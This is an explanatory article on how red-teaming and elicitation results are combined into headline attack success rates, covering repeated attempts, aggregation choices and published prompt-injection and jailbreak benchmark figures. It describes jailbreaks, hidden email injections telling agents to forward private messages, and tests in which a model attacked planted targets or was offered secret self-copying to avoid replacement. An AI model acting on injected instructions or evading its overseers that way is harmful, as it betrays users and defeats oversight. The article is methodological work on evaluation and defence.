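# How red-teaming and elicitation results are combined into headline measures of AI model risk

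## What is being combined into one figure

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model or its safeguards fail. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, tools, more computation or further training. AI developers and government institutes do both, and both produce a long record of attempts, each of which worked or did not. Most readers see only the headline figure, the single number or rating that testers use to summarise this record.

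The 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defines red teaming as an organised search for weaknesses in an AI system, often with the help of its developers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that researchers have not agreed on the scope of such testing, its structure or the criteria for assessing it. The disagreement extends to the most common headline figure, the attack success rate (ASR). ASR is usually the share of goals on which the testers succeeded, where a goal is one harmful request or one task. In some reports it is the share of attempts that succeeded, where an attempt is one try at a goal and yields one output. If testers make ten attempts at each of ten goals and succeed exactly once on every goal, the ASR is 100% by goals and 10% by attempts.

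### Capability, safeguards and propensity

A headline figure may describe what a model can do (capability), how well the protections around it hold (safeguards), or how often it misbehaves without being asked to (propensity). *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as the model's behavioural tendencies. So a model may know how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as the technical measures developers use to stop people from getting harmful information or actions out of a model.

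OpenAI published all three kinds of figure for one model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a capability figure of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Its safeguard figure comes from OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure propensity, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving its task. Sol tried to attack the planted targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

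A higher exploit score means more danger and a higher refusal rate means less, so an average of the two would be meaningless. One measure also can't stand in for another. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that put models under pressure to misuse tools, found that the propensity to behave unsafely was largely independent of general capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains that a risk assessment needs both, because capability affects what harm is possible and propensity affects how likely the model is to cause it.

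The test conditions matter as much as the property being measured. OpenAI ran the planted-target tests without its cyber safeguards and warns that the percentages do not describe normal production use. A safeguard figure also depends on which layers of protection the testers left on, since a developer may train the model to refuse requests, run separate programs that screen its traffic, and act against suspicious accounts. Some safeguard figures measure time instead of a percentage. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations in how long the institute's red teamers took to find a universal jailbreak, one method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. The time rose from minutes to several hours, though the red teamers still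 found some way past every system they tested.

These properties should also be calculated differently. The measure of what a model can do should be the best result that competent testers could get from it, while the measure of how often it misbehaves should be a rate across situations like the ones it will meet. Safeguards could be measured by the best result if the concern is one determined attacker, or by a rate if the concern is ordinary abusive users.

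### The table of results

Each of these figures summarizes a table with four dimensions: goals, methods, settings and repeated attempts. Methods are ways of prompting or attacking the model that a tester can apply to several goals. Settings include the standing instructions given to the model, the tools it has, and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. Attempts are repeated because a model with some randomness may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Each combination of goal, method, setting and attempt yields one output, which a judge (a person, a program or another model) marks 1 for success or 0 for failure.

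Such tables get large quickly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper from Microsoft, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reran an earlier experiment on two small open models. They sent 100 harmful requests as written under 49 different settings and collected 49 outputs for each request in each setting. That comes to 240,100 marks for each model, not counting any jailbreak attempts.

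To reduce the table to one number, the tester has to choose, for each dimension, whether to average over it, take the best value found along it, or hold it fixed. One chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains three different choices. For a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, OpenAI reports the share of attacks that the model refused. For attackers who adapt over several turns, it reports a worst case, in which the model gets credit only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n attempts allowed. For malicious instructions hidden in third-party content, it averages over queries, and by that measure robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. All three are reasonable, but the scores can't be compared on one scale, because a model that resists 99% of single attempts may do badly when it has to resist every one of several hundred.

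### Estimands and threat models

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical analogy to explain what a figure of this kind measures. Suppose one jailbreak method succeeds on 65% of goals and an older one on 40%. Now suppose that in a clinical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. The first rate is clearly higher in both cases, but a doctor who calls the new treatment better is making a claim about patients who were never in the trial. The survival rate among the participants is an estimate of the rate the doctor cares about, which is survival in the wider population and is called the estimand. The doctor is also making a value judgement, since three-year survival leaves out side effects and cost.

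An attack success rate is an estimate too, and Chouldechova and colleagues define its estimand by means of a threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion, which settles exactly which outputs count as undesirable;
- a distribution of goals, which settles what kinds of harmful request matter and in what proportions;
- the attacker's conditions, meaning the resources, information and constraints under which the attacker works.

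The way of collapsing the table then fixes the exact form of the estimand. In the simplest case, with one attempt per goal, it is the probability

α = Pr[ s(R, P) = 1 ]

where P is a goal taken at random from the distribution, R is the model's output under the stated conditions, and s is the true success criterion, which equals 1 when the output really is undesirable. What the testers compute is

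ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ, Pᵢ)

the average of the judge's marks J over the n goals on their list. Two substitutions have taken place. The judge's mark stands in for the true criterion, and a finite list of requests stands in for the whole distribution.

*New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two things that a reported average might mean. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of that population. In data from 22 leading language models, NIST found pairs that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If an evaluator doesn't say which accuracy is being estimated, readers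 can't tell whether one model is better than another.

The AI Security Institute similarly advises developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent. It also sees value in developers naming the threat actors they have in mind and the assumptions they are making. Developers who do all of this have written most of a threat model before testing starts.

### When two figures can be compared

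Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two success rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate validly measures its own estimand.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Adding patients would not make the comparison valid. A medical journal would reject the paper, but they found comparisons of this sort in well-cited work on jailbreaks. In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for a rival, GCG, on the open model Llama 2 13B Chat. They judged one output per goal for GCG, but for Generation Exploitation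 they collected 392 outputs per goal (eight from each of 49 settings), had a scoring model pick the most promising, and judged that one. The 0.89 is therefore close to what testers call ASR@k, the share of goals on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, with k equal to 392, while the 0.31 is a single-attempt rate. Generation Exploitation may still be the stronger method, but these two numbers are not enough to establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would be more even to allow GCG 392 tries at each goal as well.

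A subtler mismatch can arise even when every model faces identical prompts. OpenAI tested Astra with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts from attacker models that had been instructed to break earlier GPT models. Those older models refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says in the system card is expected. Chouldechova and colleagues call an attack developed against the model under test a direct attack, and one carried over from another model a transfer attack. The older models faced something close to direct attacks, while Astra faced transfer attacks. Some of the gap between them must reflect that difference, though OpenAI's separate tests with adaptive attackers also favoured Astra.

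Measurements can be invalid even when the estimands match. The plainest failures occur when the list of goals includes harmless requests, because a high success rate on such a list is weak evidence about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, who had reported that models complied with 31% to 52% of them without a jailbreak. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Complying would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities; seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

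The mix of goals can mislead in the same way when testers compare categories of risk. If a model fails more often on requests about hate speech than on requests about crime, the hate-speech requests may have been easier to get through. The comparison would be sound if both sets of requests came from real users, because the figures would then describe failure rates in actual use. Few test sets are built this way. OpenAI's set of difficult conversations, for example, consists of cases chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

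Even scores on the same test may not be comparable. If a newer model has seen the questions in training, its score no longer measures what the older model's score measured. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, so it built a second set from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Errors by the judge also threaten validity, and they may affect some models or methods more than others.

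Propensity figures have their own validity problem. Many come from questionnaires, in which a tester describes a situation in a few lines and asks the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast one such prompt with what an agent (a model connected to tools, so that it can act) would receive in a real office. The prompt tells the model outright that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. In the office, the news of the replacement appears in one cheerful email among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody offers the agent a choice between two options. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is open. Still, anyone who treats a questionnaire score as a rate of real misbehaviour should give reasons to think that the answers predict what the model does.

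A confidence interval measures how much a figure might change if the testers drew their sample again. It doesn't account for these faults, such as using harmless goals or giving one method 392 chances and the other only one, because they don't come from sample size.

Much red teaming doesn't have to meet these demands. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that aims only to prove that a failure exists or to find one nobody had thought of. The Singapore Consensus mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release. Showing that this weakness exists doesn't require a success rate. The demands apply when someone calculates a success rate and compares it with another number.

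### A running example

Suppose testers have four goals and three methods, keep every setting fixed, and use a judge that never makes mistakes. Each entry below is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method B | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Method C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Each attempt with Method A has about a 20% chance of success on Goal 1 and no chance on the other goals. Method B has about a 10% chance on Goal 2 and none on the others. Method C has a 1% chance on each of three goals. No method works on Goal 4. Real testers never see these chances, only the judge's score for each attempt, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

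Honest summaries of this table run from 2.75% to nearly 100%. Later sections derive them.

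## Repeated attempts at the same goal

In the running example, each attempt at Goal 1 with Method C has a 1% chance of succeeding. A tester who makes one attempt will nearly always record a failure, but a tester who makes a hundred attempts with the same model, method and goal will record at least one success about 63% of the time. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows k, the number of attempts the testers made at each goal.

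### From one attempt to many

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a goal succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The only alternative to k failures is at least one success, which has probability

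1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for ten and 63.4% for a hundred. Ten attempts give nearly ten times the chance of one, but growth then slows because an extra attempt makes a difference only if all the earlier ones failed. The chance passes one half after roughly 0.7/p attempts, or 69 attempts when p is 1%.

ASR@k for a list of m goals is the average of this quantity over the goals:

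ASR@k = (1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

where pᵢ is the chance of success per attempt on goal i. Chouldechova and colleagues call the same measure "Top 1 of K", and people who test capabilities call it pass@k. In the running example it gives these figures:

| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 5% | 22.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Method B | 2.5% | 16.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
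| Method C | 0.75% | 7.2% | 47.5% | 75.0% |

Method A looks almost seven times as good as Method C at one attempt, but Method C overtakes it at the 41st attempt and looks nearly twice as good at a hundred. Both rankings are correct, because Method A is better for an attacker who gets a handful of tries before someone closes the account, and Method C is better for one who can make hundreds.

Every method's success rate also has a ceiling, which is the share of goals on which the method has any chance of succeeding. Method A reaches its ceiling of 25% early, and further attempts won't raise its success rate because it can't succeed on the other three goals.

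### Why the one-attempt average is not enough

Putting a published one-attempt rate straight into the formula can overstate the success rate over repeated attempts, because the published rate may be an average over goals with different chances of success. Method A's one-attempt ASR of 5% is the average of one goal at 20% and three at zero. Its correct ASR@100 is 25%, but the formula gives 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

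Averaging the chances first and then applying the formula gives a figure that is either correct or too high, because raising p from 0 to 5% adds far more to the chance of a success in 100 attempts than raising it from 15% to 20%. The excess is large when successes cluster on a few goals and small when they are spread evenly. For Method C, which works equally well on three goals out of four, averaging first gives 52.9% instead of 47.5%.

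A one-attempt average therefore gives only a range for ASR@k. If attempts at each goal are independent, the lowest possible ASR@k is the average itself, which occurs when every goal either always succeeds or always fails. The highest is the shortcut figure, which is correct when all goals are equally hard. For an average of 5% and 100 attempts, the range is 5% to 99.4%.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists hidden instructions 99.79% of the time, averaged over queries, which is a failure rate of 0.21%. An attacker with 15 independent tries at each query might succeed on between 0.21% and 3.1% of queries. The upper limit is about 15 times the lower, even though 15 tries is a modest number.

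### Estimating ASR@k from a record of attempts

Testers don't know p. They know that they made n attempts at a goal and that c of them succeeded. The obvious estimate puts c/n in place of p, which gives the plug-in formula

1 − (1 − c/n)^k

A better one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a (and has nothing to do with Method C). To see where this comes from, imagine drawing k of the n recorded attempts at random, without putting any back. C(n, k) counts all the possible draws, and C(n − c, k) counts those made up entirely of failures. The ratio is the share of draws with no success, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one.

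Suppose a tester makes ten attempts, one succeeds, and the tester wants ASR@5. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts out of ten, and 126 of them exclude the successful one, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.50. The plug-in formula gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41.

The second estimator is unbiased, which means that its estimates average out to the true value if someone repeats the whole ten-attempt test many times. Suppose the real chance of success per attempt is 10%, so the true ASR@5 is 0.41. Some tests will produce no successes, some one, and some two or more. Across all of them, the unbiased estimates average 0.41, while the plug-in estimates average about 0.35, which makes the model look safer than it is. The plug-in estimate is exactly right in tests with one success, but only because the observed success rate then happens to equal the real 10%.

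An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate in a single test. About 35% of these ten-attempt tests would contain no success, and both formulas would then return zero. Making many more than k attempts reduces this variation. With exactly k attempts, the unbiased estimator can only return 0 or 1 for each goal, so a finer-grained result requires averaging over many goals. The estimator is undefined when k exceeds n, the number of attempts made, so predicting the result of 1,000 attempts from 100 requires further assumptions about how the chances of success vary.

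### When attempts are not independent

This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, an assumption that can fail in either direction. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same reply to the same prompt every time, so ASR@100 equals ASR@1. A tester who ran each prompt once at that setting and then applied the formula would report successes that could never occur.

Attackers who learn push the figure the other way. If an attacker reads each refusal and rewrites the prompt, the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next, and the formula becomes

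1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

where each p is the chance of success on that attempt, given that every earlier one failed. If the first attempt has a 1% chance and each rewrite adds one percentage point, ten attempts succeed 43% of the time. Ten independent attempts at 1% succeed 9.6% of the time.

The unbiased estimator is also invalid here because it treats the recorded attempts as interchangeable. If an attacker fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth, the estimator gives an ASR@1 of 10%, even though the first attempt failed and the successful prompt might not have existed without the nine failures. For an attacker who learns from earlier attempts, the valid way to measure ASR@10 is to run the full ten-attempt process on many goals and count how many succeed.

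### A comparison of 392 attempts with one

Chouldechova and colleagues use this arithmetic to work out how much the difference in number of attempts could affect the comparison between Generation Exploitation (0.89, best of 392 attempts) and GCG (0.31, one attempt). A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. If every request on the list were like that, the same model would score 1% with one attempt per request and 98% with the best of 392.

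Huang and colleagues could easily have given GCG as many attempts. For each goal, its search had already produced 500 candidate prompts, some possibly repeats, but they judged only one output, from the last prompt.

Reading 0.89 as a danger to the public also assumes that somebody can find the one good output among the 392. The scoring model did this well enough, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that letting the judge pick directly would have raised the success rate only modestly. Finding the good output is harder in some fields than in others. Someone with 392 candidate exploits can run them all to see which one works, but someone with 392 candidate recipes for a toxin may have no safe or cheap way to identify the right one, in which case ASR@392 overstates the help the model gives them. Pass@k on capability tasks has the same limitation.

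Huang and colleagues had also concluded that models are more vulnerable under some sampling settings than others. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the one-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 rose steadily with temperature. Raising the temperature lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-attempt average, but ASR@49 rose because even a small chance of success on each attempt becomes much larger over 49 attempts.

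Two sets of requests with the same one-attempt success rate can have very different values of ASR@49, the share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 attempts. If two requests in ten always succeed and the other eight never do, both rates are 0.2. If all ten have a 20% chance on each attempt, the one-attempt rate is still 0.2, but ASR@49 is almost 1.

Chouldechova and colleagues then asked whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than simply repeating the original request. Chu and colleagues had given 17 jailbreak methods around 50 attempts at each of 160 requests, but had sent each unmodified request only once as a baseline. That baseline scored 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each at a high temperature, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of them. In the original study, the best jailbreak had scored 88%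 on this model, and most had scored below 60%.

The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so the gap between them shouldn't be taken literally. The harmless requests on the list also inflate every figure in the study. Llama 2 is an old model, and its scores are no guide to current systems. The result is about measurement, since most of a method's apparent power could have come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a new jailbreak by its best of k attempts show that it clearly beats k plain repetitions. They also suggest a tougher baseline, in which the tester makes a small random change to the request each time.

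### Prompt injection by number of attempts

Some of the most detailed published figures broken down by number of attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read during a task. For example, an email might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's private messages. Anthropic reports such results in its system cards, the documents it publishes with its new models. The results come from two kinds of test, and k counts a different thing in each.

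In one kind of repeated-attempt measure, k is the number of stored attacks tried. The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write injections against leading models. It keeps the attacks that work on several models and replays them against new ones, without revising them in response to the replies. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports early results in which attacks got through to that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the later figures would have been 38% and 99%. The actual rate is slightly lower at ten attempts and far lower at a hundred, as expected when attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others.

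Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from a later Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 stored attacks. Fable 5.1 scored 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at 15. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others scored between 24% and 53%.

Fable 5.1's rates are based on very few successful attacks. Anthropic reports five in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%. Multiplying that by 10 and 15 gives 0.7% and 1.05%, almost exactly the published results for 10 and 15 attempts, as expected when the chance of success is this small. Two or three more successes would have raised the 15-attempt figure by about half. That uncertainty is too small to affect the comparison with models at 24% or more, but it matters when comparing the most robust models.

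Using the same number of attempts, k, doesn't make different editions of a benchmark comparable. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (July 2026) relayed an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Anthropic was reporting 4.8% for Opus 5 within the same number of attempts. In between, it had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and had begun testing with its blocking classifiers on, which screen requests and can hand them to an older model.

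An earlier revision changed a figure much more. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 16.5% within 100 attempts for the older Opus 4.5, compared with the 63% The Decoder had reported. Anthropic and Gray Swan had by then corrected grading errors, and the new figure covered only instructions hidden in third-party material, not attacks by the user.

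Success rates reported without the number of attempts, k, are even harder to use. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates from a newer Gray Swan tracker, including 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but doesn't give the number of attempts. These two rates can be compared with each other if Gray Swan tested both models the same way. But 2.3% on one attempt would be a much worse result than 2.3% within 15, so we can't tell from these figures whether Argon is more or less robust than Fable 5.1.

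### An attacker with 200 attempts

The other kind of test uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan builds and trains. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario, and the model fails the scenario if any attempt succeeds. In the February card, Anthropic describes an adaptive attacker that uses its 200 attempts to refine its attack. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic says Gray Swan trained the attacker on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new models. Much of the attacker's learning therefore took place before the counted attempts began.

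The February results include a test in which Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, and without added safeguards, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and on 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. If every attempt had been independent and had the same 17.8% chance of success, the probability of a scenario withstanding all 200 would have been less than one in a quadrillion. Either the chances differed greatly between scenarios or the attempts depended on one another. The two rates aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, but a log of each attempt could be.

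Every 200-attempt rate in this test is a multiple of one fourteenth, so the test probably had 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic gives for the equivalent test of Fable 5.1. The attacker would then have broken 11 of the 14. If these were a random sample of possible scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 52% to 92%. The 17.8% isn't a multiple of one fourteenth, so it can't come from one attempt at each of 14 scenarios and must be an average over more attempts. If those include later attempts by an attacker that was improving, the 17.8% overstates the success rate of a first attempt.

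Opus 4.5 had a one-attempt rate of 28.0% in the same test, so Opus 4.6 looks clearly better on that measure. Within 200 attempts, however, both models reached 78.6%. Added safeguards lowered Opus 4.6's rates to 9.7% for one attempt and 57.1% within 200.

The choice of attacker mattered even more than the number of attempts. An earlier, weaker version of Shade succeeded against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking in 0.29% of single attempts and in 7.14% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Against the same configuration, the stronger version succeeded in 20.0% of single attempts and 85.7% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the attacker was optimised against Claude and the scenarios were simplified so that the model would always encounter the injection.

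For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The last column below is a calculation of how many scenarios would have had at least one success if every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed. All rows are for models with thinking enabled and without Anthropic's extra screening for injections.

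| Test and model | Successful attempts | Scenarios lost | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 |
| Computer use, Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 4 |

Successes cluster in nearly every row. The exception is Fable 5.1's computer-use result, where the attacker succeeded only twice in 2,800 attempts, too few to show clustering. Successes also cluster in the browser tests, which used stored attacks and ten attempts per scenario. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts, and all 29 successes fell in 10 of the 110 scenarios. If attacks had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, the successes would have been spread over about 26.

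The computer-use rows also include a small, real example of Methods A and C ranking two models in opposite orders. Five attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario, while two succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario. Opus 5 therefore did worse than Fable 5.1 when counting attempts but better when counting scenarios. Anthropic rightly treats the difference in attempts as noise, and a difference of one scenario out of 14 is no stronger as evidence.

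Fable 5.1's 9.26% attack success rate in coding fairly describes the system as Anthropic configured it for the test, but it mostly measures a different model. When a classifier flags a request as related to cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1, and in this test it supplied 95% of the valid responses. The attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 200 attempts at one scenario may therefore be split between the two models.

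Gray Swan has since trained a stronger coding attacker. Against it, Opus 5 lost all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, Fable 5.1 lost 38 and Sonnet 5 lost 36. These counts barely distinguish the models, although the share of attempts that succeeded differed widely, at 90.93%, 56.87% and 19.47% respectively. Results from a single attempt are also uninformative when attacks rarely succeed, as with the stored attacks, where only five succeeded in 7,124 runs. If results are published at several values of k, the number of attempts, nobody has to guess in advance which value will be informative.

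The right number of attempts, k, for a risk assessment depends on the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both are reasons to give the 200-attempt rates less weight. But Anthropic also describes an attacker who sends one malicious email to a thousand inboxes, which amounts to a thousand attempts even though each person is contacted only once.

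Suppose an attacker sends the same email to a thousand agents, and injections of this kind succeed 0.1% of the time on average. If success depends on randomness in each agent, the attacker will compromise one inbox on average and has a 63% chance of compromising at least one. If it depends on the email's wording, and one wording in a thousand works on every agent while the rest work on none, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of compromising all thousand inboxes and a 99.9% chance of compromising none. The success rate for a single attempt is 0.1% in both cases. To tell them apart, a tester has to run each email many times and publish its results separately.

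## Combining goals, methods and settings

After choosing a number of attempts, a tester still has to combine several methods and goals into one figure. The result depends on whether the tester averages first or picks the best first.

In the running example, the twelve chances of success add up to 0.33, so their average is 2.75%. A tester who averages each method over the four goals and then reports the best method gets 5%, from Method A. A tester who picks the best method for each goal and then averages the results gets (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.01 + 0)/4, or 7.75%.

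More attempts widen the range much further. Suppose the testers make 100 attempts at every goal with every method, and count a goal as achieved if at least one attempt succeeds. They will almost certainly achieve Goals 1 and 2, have a 63.4% chance of achieving Goal 3, and never achieve Goal 4.

| Way of collapsing the table | Figure |
|---|---|
| Average of all twelve chances | 2.75% |
| Best single method | 5% |
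| Best method for each goal | 7.75% |
| Share of goals that fall to 100 attempts with every method | 65.8% |
| Chance that at least one goal falls in those attempts | nearly 100% |

The three methods together succeed on 65.8% of goals with 300 attempts at each goal, while 300 attempts with Method C alone would succeed on 71.3%. Method C succeeds on 47.5% of goals in 100 attempts, but the 18-point gain from adding Methods A and B overstates the benefit of variety because it also reflects 200 more attempts at each goal. A pool of methods, like a new jailbreak, needs a baseline with the same total number of attempts.

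### Averaging first or choosing first

Let a(m, g) be the chance that method m succeeds on goal g. Then, for any table,

max over m of [ mean over g of a(m, g) ] ≤ mean over g of [ max over m of a(m, g) ]

On each goal, the method with the highest average chance of success does at most as well as the best method for that goal. Its average over the goals is therefore at most the average of the best methods' chances. The two averages are equal only if a single method is at least as good as all the others on every goal.

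The right-hand side also has an upper limit, because the best chance on a goal can't exceed the sum of all the methods' chances on it. In the running example the methods average 5%, 2.5% and 0.75%, so those averages alone put the per-goal best between 5% and 8.25%. With many methods the range becomes very wide. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a post about software for attacking image classifiers, gives the extreme case, in which each of n attacks works on a different one of n inputs. With 100 attacks, each has a success rate of 1%, but choosing the best attack for each input gives a success rate of 100%.

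Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish two estimands. A universal metric is the success rate of one method, such as a fixed template with a slot for the harmful request, applied to every goal. A goal-specific metric lets the attacker use a different method for each goal. The two differ in when the attacker has to choose a method. Somebody who sells one jailbreak template to many customers must choose it before knowing what they will ask for, and the universal metric measures the danger from that seller. An attacker with one particular goal can choose a method to suit it, which raises the success rate in the running example from 5% to 7.75%.

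The 7.75% applies to an attacker who already knows which method suits which goal. An attacker who doesn't know can try all three methods once, which takes three attempts instead of one, and will succeed at least once on 8.2% of goals. The jailbreak literature usually counts successes this way when reporting goal-specific rates.

Published labels are a poor guide to which metric a paper used. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for a goal-specific rate in their jailbreak study. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the paper introducing the GPTFuzzer jailbreak uses the same term for the success rate of the single best template.

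The number of methods also matters. Adding a method can raise or lower an average, but it can't lower a maximum. Adding ten useless methods to the running example would cut the average from 2.75% to 0.63% without making the model any safer. An average over methods is therefore informative only if the mix of methods resembles what attackers use.

Testers must also choose whether to fix the model's settings or take the best result across them, and the sensible choice depends on who controls the settings. A person using a chatbot through its website can't change the temperature or the developer's standing instructions, so the tester should hold both at their deployed values. For an open-weight model, the tester should use the best result across settings, because anyone running the model can change both.

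### Worst cases in image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers faced this problem years before chatbot jailbreaks. An attack on a classifier makes small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it, and robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines, recommends calculating robust accuracy from the worst result across all attacks for each picture. Reporting each attack separately can make two defences hard to compare, because one may be stronger against attack X and the other against attack Y. The guidelines also note that the result of the strongest single attack is often very close to the per-picture worst case.

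Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that runs four different attacks with fixed settings. A classifier gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail. They applied the test to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

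*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses AutoAttack and calls it a popular benchmark. RobustBench, a leaderboard of more than 120 defended classifiers, lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy from any evaluation, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. Reporting both is useful because the AutoAttack figures are comparable, since every classifier faces the same four attacks, and the best known figure can reflect stronger attacks designed for one particular defence.

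### The agent red-teaming competition

The average and the maximum differed greatly in a public competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated workplaces. In each workplace, the attackers tried to make the agent carry out one forbidden behaviour, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. Prizes totalled $171,800.

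Gray Swan (2025) published the counts for each model, which add up to 62,137 successful attacks in 1,797,957 chats, or 3.5%. But contestants broke all 22 models on every behaviour at least once, so each model scored 100% when measured by the share of behaviours ever broken.

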